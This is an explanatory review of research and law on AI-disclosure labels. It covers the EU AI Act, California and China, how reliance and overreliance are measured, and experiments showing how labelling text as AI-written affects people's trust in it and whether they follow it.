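# Does telling users a reply came from AI change how much they rely on it?

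## What an AI label says and how reliance is measured

An AI label is a notice that an AI produced a text or that the reader is talking to an AI. Chatbot companies put these notices in the chat window, and publishers put them on articles. China made some of them compulsory in 2025, and California and the European Union followed in 2026. The argument for labels is that people who know a machine wrote a reply will treat it with suitable care. Care matters because chatbots such as ChatGPT answer almost any question fluently and give some wrong answers in the same assured tone as right ones.

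Experiments on whether a label produces that care do not obviously agree, partly because researchers have tested different notices, compared them with different alternatives and measured different outcomes.

### Notices in a chat and marks on a finished text

Some labels appear during a live conversation. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. One group saw a banner above the chat throughout: "This chatbot is AI, not human." The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) suggest similar wording for companies, "You are interacting with an AI system".

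Other labels go on finished, published text. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. About half saw a version that ended with a small circular "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". The EU now offers publishers free icons for this purpose. PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline* (2026) describes a basic "AI" icon, one for fully AI-generated content and one for human work partly altered with AI.

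Readers probably learn more from one kind of label than from the other. Someone who types a question into a chat window and gets four paragraphs back in seconds already has a fair idea of what wrote them, but a reader of a news page has no such clue. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested the EU's mark for AI-generated content in a live chat. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, who wrote it, warn that their results do not settle whether labels are useful in social media feeds, where people may not otherwise know who or what produced a post.

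A bare AI label gives only the source of a reply, and its wording is the same whether the reply is right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues also tried a warning banner that added a fact about the chatbot's behaviour: "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". A purpose disclosure instead tells people what the system is meant to get them to think or do, and for whom.

### What the law requires

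Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets out duties that have applied since 2 August 2026. Three of them concern text.

Under Article 50(1), companies that provide chatbots and similar systems must design them so that people learn they are interacting with an AI. In its guidelines, the European Commission considers one prominent notice before the first exchange enough in most cases, but not a line in the terms and conditions or calling the system an "assistant". It expects repeated reminders in riskier settings, such as health advice, financial advice and AI companions. A provider can skip the notice where the AI is obvious, which the Commission limits to cases with "almost no doubt left". That exempts a coding assistant open only to professional developers, but not a chatbot on a public help desk whose replies users might take for a person's. The duty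 covers only direct interaction, so if a customer service agent drafts a reply with AI and checks it properly before sending it, the customer does not have to be told.

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark their systems' output in a form that software can detect. Readers cannot see such a mark, so it is not an AI label in the sense used here. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave providers until 2 December 2026 to comply for systems that were on the market before 2 August that year. Jonniaux (2026), in *AI Act*, reported on the eve of the December deadline that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude would have to "sign" everything they produce.

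Article 50(4) covers the visible labelling of finished text. It binds organisations that use AI professionally, and for text it applies only to publications meant to inform the public on matters of public interest. These publications need no label if a human has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. So a newspaper article that an editor has checked needs no label, and neither does a student's AI-written homework. Where a label is required, the European Commission wants readers to get the information at first exposure, for example at the start of the text. The sentence that Wang and colleagues placed at the end of their article would probably come too late.

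The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the law. The Commission approved their content on 20 July 2026, but they would apply only from formal adoption, once every translation was ready (European Commission, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026). The Commission's publication page, last updated on 5 November, now describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages (European Commission, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems*, 2026). A company that breaches Article 50 itself can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

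California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, is narrower. It covers companion chatbots, which are systems that can meet a user's social needs through humanlike conversation. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must give clear notice that it is artificially generated and not human. The operator must always notify users it knows are minors and, by default, repeat the notice at least every three hours of continuous use, with a reminder to take a break.

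China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, go further in requiring labels on finished text. Services such as chatbots and writing tools must add a label that users can perceive, which in text can go at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in between. They must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata. Platforms that spread the content must check for the hidden label and add their own visible notice.

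None of these laws requires a statement about whether the reply is right. Yet the European Commission, following the AI Act's preamble, says the chat notice is meant to help people make informed decisions, avoid overreliance and calibrate their trust. Experiments can test whether the notice changes behaviour in these ways.

### What to compare a label with

A labelling rule only adds a notice to text that would otherwise have none. To test the effect of that change, researchers can give two randomly chosen groups the same text or chatbot and show the label to only one group. Wang and colleagues used this design, as did Ibrahim and colleagues. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also never sent the chatbot's server any information about which group a participant was in, so the chatbot could not adapt its arguments to the label.

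Many other experiments put an "AI" label on one copy of a text and a "human" label on another. This measures readers' preference between the two sources, but not the effect of a rule requiring AI text to be labelled. Suppose, for illustration, that readers rate an article's accuracy at 3.5 out of 5 with no label, 3.4 with an AI label and 3.9 with a human label. The preference for the human source is 0.5 points, but the rule would lower the article's rating by only 0.1 points. The other 0.4 comes from the human label, which the rule would not add to other texts.

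How much the two designs' results differ depends on what people assume when they see no label. If readers of a news page assume a journalist wrote the article, they will treat an unlabelled copy much like a human-labelled one, and both designs should give similar results. In a chat window, most people assume they are talking to a machine, so they already treat an unlabelled reply like an AI-labelled one. Adding an AI label could then change nothing, even among people who would much rather have talked to a human.

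### Trust, reliance and persuasion

Trust is a person's stated opinion that a source is dependable. Researchers usually measure it with a rating scale. Ibrahim and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 7, with separate items for moral trust and for trust in the system's performance. Wang and colleagues asked about perceived accuracy, which is similar to trust but is an opinion about one text rather than its source.

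Reliance is what a person does with the reply, such as adopting the answer, adjusting an estimate or changing a choice. It can easily differ from trust. Someone may say in a survey that chatbots are unreliable and still copy a chatbot's answer into a form because checking it would take an hour.

Persuasion is a change of opinion after reading or hearing an argument. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked 1,500 UK adults for their view on a policy before and after they talked with a chatbot that argued for it. They combined three items into a score from 0 to 100 and measured persuasion as the change in that score. Like a reliance measure, this records an actual change in people's answers, but a view on a policy usually has no agreed right answer, so the experiment cannot show whether anybody moved toward a wrong one. Measuring overreliance, which means following a reply that is wrong, requires a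 question with a known answer.

Some measures fall between trust ratings and observed behaviour. After the chat about a personal conflict, Ibrahim and colleagues asked people how far they thought they had been in the right and whether they should apologise or make amends. The answers reflect the influence of the advice better than a trust rating does, but nobody observed whether people apologised.

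### Measuring reliance

For numerical questions the standard measure is the weight of advice. A person makes a first estimate, sees the advice and makes a final estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 100 sweets, reads advice of 140 and changes their guess to 120. They moved their guess by 20, and the advice was 40 away from their first guess, so the weight of advice is 20/40 = 0.5. The weight is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it fully.

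The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate. When the two are close, small changes in the final answer produce large changes in the weight. For example, a first guess of 100, advice of 102 and a final answer of 104 give a weight of 2. Researchers commonly cap results at 0 and 1 or drop the unusual cases. A more serious limit for judging labels is that the formula doesn't include the correct answer. If the jar holds 140 sweets, a weight of 0.5 is too low, and if it holds 100, any weight above 0 makes the estimate worse. A label that lowers the average weight of advice has therefore made people rely on it less, but may or may not have made their estimates more accurate.

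In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer and colleagues (2023) proposed two measures that account for whether answers are correct. The measures suit questions with a right answer, and they also require people to give a first answer, receive advice, and then give a final answer. They include only cases where the advice could help or hurt.

- *Relative AI reliance* covers the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of them in which the person switches to the right advice. The rest are underreliance.
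- *Relative self-reliance* covers the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of them in which the person resists the wrong advice. The rest are overreliance.

Perfectly appropriate reliance would score 1 on both measures. Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse, so neither measure is very informative without the other. Both require people to write down their own answer before seeing the AI's, which people who use a chatbot at home seldom do, and writing it down may make them more attached to it.

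We can use these measures to describe what a label might do. Suppose a person answers 100 questions and gets 60 right unaided. The AI is right on 30 of the 40 the person missed and wrong on 10 of the 60 the person got right. In the figures below, which are again invented, we assume that nobody abandons a right answer when the AI agrees with it, and that questions both the person and the AI got wrong stay wrong.

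| | Switches to right advice (of 30) | Resists wrong advice (of 10) | Right answers at the end (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a label | 18 | 4 | 72 |
| Label reduces overreliance only | 18 | 6 | 74 |
| Label causes blanket distrust | 12 | 6 | 68 |
| Label has no effect | 18 | 4 | 72 |

Lawmakers hope a label will reduce overreliance, so that a person resists more wrong advice and still takes the right advice. In blanket distrust, the person resists just as much wrong advice but also turns down right advice, and ends up worse off than with no label. The same distrust would help if the chatbot were wrong much more often. The two outcomes differ in discernment, the gap between how readily a person accepts right replies and how readily they accept wrong ones. Without a label, the person in this example accepts 60% of both the right and the wrong advice, so the gap is zero. Blanket distrust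 lowers both figures to 40% and leaves the gap at zero. When only overreliance falls, the person accepts 60% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong, a gap of 20 percentage points. A trust rating or an average weight of advice could fall in either case, so neither measure can distinguish them. A label might also raise reliance if readers think the machine is better informed than they are, and they could then accept more wrong advice along with more right advice.

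Establishing the "no effect" row requires more than a statistically insignificant difference, which may only mean that the experiment had too few participants. Researchers need to set in advance the smallest difference that would matter, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr set that limit at 3.7 points in either direction on their 100-point attitude scale. Ibrahim and colleagues set theirs at 0.15 standard deviations, which most researchers would call a small effect.

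## How people judge a reply marked as AI

People tend to rate the same text slightly lower when they believe it came from an AI rather than a person. Experiments have found this with medical advice, news and emotional support. Others have found no difference, and in some, people rated the text higher when it was attributed to AI. The result depends largely on who the AI is compared with and on what readers would have assumed without a label.

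### The average penalty

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pools 440 results from two decades of experiments on how people respond to AI, with 76,142 participants in total. It expresses each result as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. This puts results from a 5-point trust scale and a 7-point quality scale in the same units. A negative d here means that people responded less favourably to AI than to a human.

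The average effect was −0.21, which is small. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who rated the human would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who rated the AI about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

The average is fairly certain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to −0.14. The 95% prediction interval, where the effect in a new study would probably fall, is much wider, from about −1.20 to 0.78. Researchers usually call a d of 0.8 large, so the next study could find a large penalty or a large bonus. If the effects follow a bell curve, as the interval assumes, about one comparison in three would favour the AI.

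This collection is only a rough guide to how people judge labelled chatbot replies. Its studies appeared between 2002 and 2023, so most predate the everyday use of chatbots, and some are about robots or investment algorithms. They compare AI with a human rather than with an unlabelled text, and only 67 of the 440 results come from observed behaviour.

Some of the variation follows a pattern, as the averages for different groups of studies show.

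| Feature of the study | Average d |
|---|---|
| The human was an expert | −0.27 |
| The human was not an expert | 0.01 |
| The AI worked with extensive autonomy | −0.28 |
| The AI had limited autonomy | −0.05 |
| People reported feelings about the AI | −0.31 |
| People judged its competence or performance | −0.11 |
| The AI performed worse than the human | −0.53 |
| The AI performed as well as the human | −0.23 |
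| The AI performed better than the human | −0.11 |

People judged AI less favorably than experts and about the same as ordinary people. Experts were the comparison in 355 of the 440 results, so the overall average mostly reflects how AI compares with them. These groups of studies may also differ in other ways, so the table can suggest causes but not establish them.

### News articles

Results are less negative in research on news. Licenji and Hoxha (2026), in *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, reviewed 47 studies, of which 28 had usable results on how crediting a story to AI rather than a journalist affected its credibility. Six found higher credibility for AI, five found lower and eight found no effect. The other nine found mixed results or an effect that depended on conditions such as the topic. Trust looked a little worse for AI. Of 15 studies, four found lower trust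 and none found higher, while six found no effect and five had mixed results.

Licenji and Hoxha suggest that results for credibility and trust differ because credibility usually concerns the article, while trust often concerns whoever produced it. For example, a reader can believe a match report written by a machine and still dislike the idea of a newspaper run by machines.

These counts do not rule out a small general penalty. The median study had about 336 participants, and a two-group experiment of that size would miss a true effect of d = −0.21 about half the time. Some of the studies that found no effect could therefore have missed a penalty as large as the one Zehnle and colleagues found. But a penalty that applied everywhere would hardly ever produce six studies in which AI authorship raised credibility. Those six results tended to come from particular settings, such as routine reporting,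 where readers may see automation as objective or efficient.

The review has much less evidence on labels themselves. Ten of the 47 studies dealt with disclosure, and only five of those gave a usable result for credibility. Two found no effect, two were mixed and one was positive. The positive study offered readers fact-checking help from a language model, which is different from telling them that a language model wrote the article.

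### Health advice

Experiments on health advice have found clearer penalties for replies marked as AI, in each case compared with replies credited to a trained professional. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed people four short exchanges in which someone asks about giving up smoking, a colonoscopy, agoraphobia or acid reflux and gets a reply. Everyone read the same replies, but one group was told they came from a doctor, another that they came from an AI chatbot, and a third that a doctor and an AI had produced them together. The third description was closest to the truth, because ChatGPT had drafted the replies and a doctor had edited them.

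In the first experiment, with 1,050 people, those who saw the doctor label rated the advice as more reliable (d = 0.28) and more empathetic (d = 0.27) than those who saw the AI label. Advice labelled as coming from both a doctor and AI was rated no higher than advice labelled as coming from AI alone. The groups did not differ on how easy they found the advice to understand, so the AI label did not lower every rating.

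A second experiment, with 1,230 people who matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity, showed the same pattern. Reis and colleagues also asked these participants how willing they would be to follow the advice. Participants were less willing under both labels that mentioned AI, by at least 0.31 standard deviations.

At the end, participants could save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the replies. About 19% did so in both the doctor and AI groups, and 23% in the joint group, a difference that chance could explain. Saving a link shows curiosity about a service rather than acceptance of its advice, so this result doesn't contradict the lower willingness to follow it. Neither measure shows whether anyone would actually follow the advice, and participants were judging replies to someone else's question.

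Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, made a similar comparison in July 2025 with 1,502 US adults. Participants read advice attributed to a human nurse, to an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or to ChatGPT. They rated the credibility of advice on two questions, about cholesterol and chest pain, at an average of 3.53 out of 5 when it was attributed to the human nurse, 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. Their ratings of whether the patient should take the advice averaged 3.36, 3.20 and 3.22 out of 4, in the same order. Describing the AI as a medical specialist made no measurable difference to either rating.

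Landrum and colleagues also varied the advice. Some participants read what most people would expect, such as going to the emergency room with chest discomfort. Others read that a heart attack was unlikely in the circumstances and that the patient should treat acid reflux. Both versions were accurate. The unexpected advice scored 0.34 points lower on credibility, about the same as the effect of the AI label. It scored 0.28 points lower on whether to take it, nearly twice the effect of the label. These drops were about the same size for the nurse and the AI, so people judged the advice by whether it matched their expectations, whoever gave it. That is a risky way to judge medical advice, and here it led them to give accurate advice lower ratings.

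Landrum and colleagues removed everyone who could not name the source, and Reis and colleagues did the same in their second experiment. Their results describe people who noticed the label, so the effect on all readers would probably be smaller. A bigger limitation is that neither team had a group who saw no label, so we can't tell whether the AI label lowered ratings or the words "doctor" and "nurse" raised them.

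### An AI label compared with no label

The experiment by Wang and colleagues does include an unlabelled group. Telling readers that ChatGPT had generated an article on basic income lowered its perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a 5-point scale and readers' interest in learning more about the policy by 0.10 points on a 4-point scale. It had no detectable effect on support for the policy or on concern about misinformation in online news. Wang and colleagues suggest that support for a policy rests on settled political views, which one notice is unlikely to shift. They drew their participants at random from British addresses, so their result is a good estimate of how such a label would have affected the British public in mid-2024, although only for one article on one topic.

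A smaller experiment on financial advice found no such penalty. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* and *Trustworthy FinAInce* (both Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) describe 285 US adults who rated advice on decisions such as paying off debt. The papers have the same authors, sample size and design, so they evidently analyze one sample and count as one piece of evidence.

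The team wrote each piece of advice in the style of a neutral AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online forum, keeping the facts and the recommendation the same. Of the participants, 100 saw correct labels, 92 saw no labels and 93 saw false ones, such as an expert label on AI-style advice. This design separates the effect of the label from the effect of the writing style.

Writing style affected ratings more than the label did. Even without labels, people rated the planner's style above the AI style on eight of ten measures, including trust and willingness to rely on the advice. In the *FinAInce* analysis, ratings with the AI label did not differ by a statistically significant amount from ratings with no label on any measure. The expert label did raise ratings, mainly of how knowledgeable the source seemed. If that holds more widely, part of the gap in the health experiments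 comes from the professional label raising ratings rather than the AI label lowering them.

AI-style advice under a false label scored higher than the same advice with no label, on overall quality and on how well it fitted the person's situation (d = 0.42 for each). Hiding the AI cannot explain the gain in fit, because the correct AI label raised that rating by almost as much (d = 0.40). *FinAInce* also found no sign that a label's effect depended on the style of the advice under it. Two of the three groups had fewer than 100 people and there were many ratings to compare, so a few isolated differences are not strong evidence. With groups this small, the experiment could also easily have missed a penalty as small as the one Wang and colleagues found.

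The labels in the two experiments may also have differed in how much new information they gave people. Readers of Wang and colleagues' mock BBC page probably assumed that a journalist had written the article. In the financial experiment, independent annotators correctly identified the intended style 92% of the time, so the AI-style advice was fairly recognisable without a label. Three quarters of the participants also used AI regularly or frequently, so the label probably gave them little new information.

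### Emotional support

A supportive message can lose some of its value when the reader learns that an AI wrote it. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, had people describe a difficult situation and then receive a reply from either a person or Microsoft's Bing Chat. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human ones did, but people felt less heard when they believed that an AI had replied. When both kinds of reply were labeled accurately, they made people feel equally heard, according to the summary in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*. Across nine studies with more than 6,000 participants, Rubin, Perry and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, also found that people rated identical AI-generated messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when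 they thought a human had written them.

The follow-up evidence is weaker. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) asked people to rate relationship advice, half of it written by people and half by GPT-4. In the first experiment, with 641 participants after exclusions, labelling advice as AI-written had no significant effect on ratings of quality or any kind of empathy. The effect on quality would have been significant at the usual threshold, but the study used a stricter one. The researchers excluded the 31% of recruits who could not recall what the instructions had said about authorship, but the remaining participants may also have paid little attention to the label. The second experiment repeated the label on every page with a robot or human symbol. Its 500 participants rated AI-labelled advice lower on overall quality (d = 0.26) and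 on whether the author seemed to share the reader's emotions (d = 0.21).

Here too, the label affected ratings less than the writing did. In the second experiment, readers rated GPT-4's advice 0.53 standard deviations higher in quality than the human advice, about twice the effect of the label. In the first, they rated AI advice higher even when both sources were correctly labelled, at an average of 3.91 out of 5 against 3.64 for human advice. The same GPT-4 texts averaged 4.13 with a human label and 4.08 with none. Festor and colleagues had deliberately chosen texts that sounded human, and readers without a label seem to have assumed a person wrote them. An AI label has more room to lower ratings of such texts than it had with the recognisably AI-style financial advice.

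People do not always turn to the source they rate higher, as *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026) reports.

### Why the label lowers ratings

Researchers have proposed several reasons why the same words seem worse when labeled as AI. Few experiments test these reasons separately, and Wang and colleagues did not design theirs to do so.

One possible explanation is that people expect a machine to be clear and consistent but not to care about them. That would fit Reis and colleagues' data, where ratings of empathy and reliability differed but ratings of ease of understanding did not. Zehnle and colleagues' averages also fit this explanation, with a larger penalty for feelings about AI than for judgements of its competence. But beliefs about competence cannot fully explain the penalty, because AI still averaged −0.23 in studies where it performed as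 well as the human. Some patients may also worry that a machine will overlook what is particular about their case. The average penalty was smaller in studies where the AI took account of individual differences (−0.13 against −0.24), though the difference was not statistically significant.

Readers may also take "AI-generated" to mean that no human checked the text. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) attribute the lower ratings of labelled headlines to this assumption of full automation. Licenji and Hoxha's review likewise found scepticism more likely when a notice implied full automation and mentioned no human oversight, and in the meta-analysis the penalty nearly disappeared when the AI had limited autonomy. If this assumption is the main cause, adding "reviewed by an editor" to a label should remove most of the penalty.

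In medical experiments by Reis and colleagues, saying that a doctor was involved did not raise ratings above those for AI alone. This was true even in the second experiment, where one group was told that a licensed doctor reviewed every response. Perhaps people doubted that the doctor had read the replies carefully, or felt that a doctor who uses a chatbot is giving them less attention. Reis and colleagues cite another study in which people trusted a human and an AI working together more after being assured that humans would keep the final decision. So the exact wording about the human's role may matter, but a general mention of human review is not always enough.

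Readers may value a kind message for the time a person spent writing it as well as for its words, which could explain why they value emotional support less when it comes from AI. Workplace Insight, in *People put a value on human connection*, offers this reading of Rubin and colleagues' findings. Their participants were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply rather than get one from a chatbot at once, and their positive feelings about a supposedly human message faded if they suspected that AI had helped to write it. Both results would also follow if people simply think a machine cannot care. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) start from that belief, noting that people see AI as unable to feel or to be emotionally invested in a relationship. An experiment could separate the two explanations by telling readers how long a human author had spent on the message. Without such a test, the effort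 explanation is plausible but has only indirect support.

Some people instead treat AI as the better expert. Landrum and colleagues measured medical scepticism with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do". The more participants agreed, the more competent they thought the AI nurse, though the correlation was weak (r = 0.18). The same did not hold for ChatGPT. Landrum and colleagues found no general belief that AI is neutral, which might otherwise have explained its appeal to people who distrust doctors. In a separate scenario about freezing eggs, participants saw the AI's advice as no less politically biased than the nurse's. Positive inferences about AI could help explain why the average study finds only a small penalty, because they partly offset the negative ones.

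### Whether the penalty is shrinking

Zehnle and colleagues found that the average penalty fell from −0.42 in studies published between 2015 and 2019 to −0.12 in those from 2020 onward. Feelings about AI improved most, from −0.60 to −0.17, but stayed negative. The penalty in judgements of its competence and performance disappeared, going from −0.31 to 0.02.

This trend may not mean that the public changed its mind, because over the same period AI improved and researchers moved on to other systems and tasks. The newest studies in the collection date from 2023, when chatbots had only just come into wide use.

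Wang and colleagues have more direct evidence that familiarity matters. Before showing the article, they gave half their participants a short explanation of generative AI and its use in news. They expected this to make the label more damaging, but it made the label less damaging. Their estimates imply that the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.24 points without the explanation and about 0.08 with it. The explanation thus removed around two thirds of the penalty, which suggests that part of the penalty came from surprise at an unfamiliar technology. The result was only modestly significant and contradicted the team's prediction, so it needs repeating. If it holds up, the penalty for a labelled news article should already be smaller than it was in 2024.

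Familiarity with AI seems to reduce the penalty for AI replies less when the alternative is a professional. ChatGPT was widely known by July 2025, when Landrum and colleagues ran their experiment, but participants still rated a nurse's advice as clearly more credible than the AI's. Those with more experience of AI rated both the AI and the nurse higher, so experience did not significantly narrow the gap. Festor and colleagues suggest that growing familiarity may explain why their first experiment found no penalty, but the penalty on quality returned in their second, when the label was harder to miss.

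These results are compatible if people increasingly accept that AI can be competent but still prefer a qualified human. In that case, an AI label would lower people's opinion of a reply less and less compared with no label, but people would still favour doctors and nurses over AI when comparing them directly. The experiments differ too much in subject, wording and measures to confirm this. A proper test would repeat the same experiment, including an unlabelled group, with new participants every year or two.

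## Whether people act on labelled advice less

People may follow a reply's recommendation even if they think a little less of the reply because an AI wrote it. Ratings can't show how often this happens, so researchers have also measured changes in people's opinions, estimates and investments, often paying participants more for better decisions. In most of these experiments, AI advice influenced people at least about as much as human advice did, with the main exceptions in finance.

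### One policy message under three labels

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) included an unlabelled group, which most experiments lack. In July 2024 the researchers asked 1,601 Americans how strongly they agreed with one of four policy statements, such as that colleges should pay athletes salaries or that social media platforms should be liable for harmful posts. Participants then read a message of about 100 words supporting the statement and answered again. GPT-4o wrote the messages, each of which cited evidence and quoted an expert, and the researchers corrected the factual errors. They chose subjects on which few people hold firm views, because a label can only weaken a message that would persuade people without it.

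Everyone assigned to the same statement read the same message. One group was told it came from "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", another was told it came from a human policy expert, and a third was told nothing about the author.

| Average on a 100-point scale | AI label | Human label | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in support for the policy | 9.4 | 10.7 | 9.4 |
| Perceived accuracy of the message | 63.5 | 64.8 | 63.9 |
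| Willingness to share it | 43.9 | 45.7 | 45.6 |

Across the three groups, support rose by 9.74 points on average. None of the differences between labels is statistically significant.

The researchers counted 94.6% of the AI-label group and 89.3% of the human-label group as believing the label, including anyone who had not wondered about the author until they were asked in the survey. In the unlabelled group, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. Many readers therefore learned something new from the AI label, which seldom happens with a label in a chat window.

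After adjusting for the topic and people's first answers, Gallegos and colleagues found that messages with an AI label raised support by 0.11 points more than messages with no label (95% interval for the difference, −1.73 to 1.96). This result is hard to reconcile with the label reducing a message's effect by more than about 1.7 points, which is a little under a fifth of the unlabelled message's effect. Messages with the AI label raised support by an estimated 1.04 points less than messages labelled as a human expert's (interval for the difference, −2.89 to 0.80). The AI label is therefore unlikely to make a message's effect much more than a quarter smaller than it would be under a human expert's name.

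Both intervals exclude a loss as large as the average rating penalty that Zehnle and colleagues found, but not a small loss. That penalty was 0.21 standard deviations, which would be about 3.5 points here, since the group figures imply a standard deviation of roughly 16 or 17 points for changes in support. Gallegos and colleagues planned their sample to detect a difference of 3 points and acknowledge that they could have missed a smaller one.

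Two further results are weak evidence that people follow advice less when it is labelled as coming from AI than when it is labelled as coming from a human expert. When the team dropped people who did not believe their label, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to −1.82 points, just short of statistical significance. But about twice as many people had doubted the human label as the AI one, so dropping them may have left groups that were no longer comparable. Older participants also moved 3.13 points less under the AI label than under the human one (interval −5.80 to −0.46). The team examined five characteristics and found nothing similar for the other four, so this result needs repeating. Older participants may also have given the human expert's advice extra weight, rather than discounting the AI's.

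The AI label barely changed opinions of the message either, so this experiment does not show people disliking AI text and following it anyway. Compared with no label, it lowered perceived accuracy by 0.4 points out of 100, and a drop of more than about 3 points is unlikely given the standard errors. Wang and colleagues' penalty for a labelled news article would be about 4 points on the same scale. The wording may explain the difference, since Gallegos and colleagues called their AI an expert, while Wang and colleagues' notice named only ChatGPT. A label that didn't call the AI an expert might have had a somewhat larger effect on persuasion too.

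### Algorithm aversion and appreciation

The debate over whether people follow advice from machines predates chatbots. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) used the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported six experiments in which ordinary people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The two findings do not directly contradict each other, since Dietvorst and colleagues studied people who had seen the algorithm fail.

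In later experiments, people's response to labelled advice varied with the task and with the human source it was compared to. *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024) reviews several of these experiments. Castelo and colleagues (2019) found stronger aversion in tasks that people see as subjective. Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) found that people were more likely to follow advice labelled as AI than identical advice credited to their peers.

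Early work found that knowing the source of dishonest advice did little to protect people from its influence. Leib and colleagues (2024) reported that advice encouraging dishonesty made people more dishonest, whether it came from a human or an AI. The European's *AI found to make people 15% more likely to lie, study warns* describes what appears to be the same work, in which people could earn more by misreporting a die roll. Participants who knew the advice came from an algorithm still cheated.

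### Decisions with money at stake

Experiments that pay participants for good decisions are a stricter test of aversion, because participants who reject sound advice out of dislike for machines lose money.

Two experiments at City, University of London, measured preferences and behaviour in the same people. Musso (2023) and Musso (2024) describe them in a poster and a conference abstract, both titled *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*. The 716 participants rated which adviser they preferred on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human) and played an investment game. The game had 32 rounds in the first experiment and 26 in the second. In each round, participants chose an amount to invest, saw advice from an AI or a human, and made a final choice.

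In the first experiment, the average preference was 56.8, slightly on the human side. The average weight of advice was 0.43, about the same for the AI as for the human. Only people with a strong preference gave more weight to the kind of adviser they favoured. The second experiment replicated these results. The pressetext news agency item *KI-Skeptiker nicht vor deren Einfluss geschützt* reported in November 2026 that a new study at the university, now City St George's, had likewise found that disliking AI does not reduce its influence on people's decisions. The new study may draw on the same experiments, so it is safest not to count it as separate evidence.

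Students at Osaka University relied on ChatGPT more than on one another. Fu and Hanaki gave 87 of them 30 Japanese news articles and paid them to estimate what percentage of each a human had written. GPT-2, an early language model, had written the rest. After making a first estimate, each student saw ChatGPT's estimate or another student's and could revise their own. Students gave ChatGPT's estimates more weight, although these were almost as far from the true percentage as the students' estimates, with average errors of 27.9 and 28.1 percentage points.

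People might expect a machine to be good at recognising machine-written text, so the Osaka result may not extend to other tasks. It also comes from comparing ChatGPT with fellow students. In a follow-up, participants gave linguistic experts more weight than peers. Participants relied on the experts less than on ChatGPT in the main experiment, but more in the follow-up. Fu and Hanaki suspect that beliefs about AI's ability to detect AI text changed between the two experiments.

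*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (Merkle, 2025) describes three experiments in which 1,176 people received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. They followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them, though these differences were smaller once they had seen interim results on their investments. Yet when participants could choose their adviser, most chose the professional. ChatGPT and the professional each produced their own recommendations, so ChatGPT's may have been better or better explained. Knowing that the advice came from an AI evidently did not stop people following it, but these experiments cannot show whether it made them more willing to.

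Gertjan Verdickt and Francesco Stradi found the opposite with stock market forecasts. In August 2024 they asked 1,800 American investors what return they expected from the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, over the next 12 months. The investors then all read the same forecast of 5%, credited to analysts at the bank Goldman Sachs, to Goldman Sachs analysts using AI tools, or to an AI model alone. Afterwards they gave a new estimate, with €50 bonuses for the five who came closest to the actual return.

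*Do people trust AI on financial decisions?* (Verdickt, 2024) concludes that investors prefer human expertise. On average, investors moved about half the distance from their first estimate to the forecast, but they moved less when the Goldman Sachs analysts behind it had used AI. When the forecast came from an AI model alone, the clearest reduction was in the return investors expected relative to the risk they perceived. Goldman Sachs' reputation may have given its analysts an advantage over an unnamed AI, but it cannot explain why they had less influence when they used AI.

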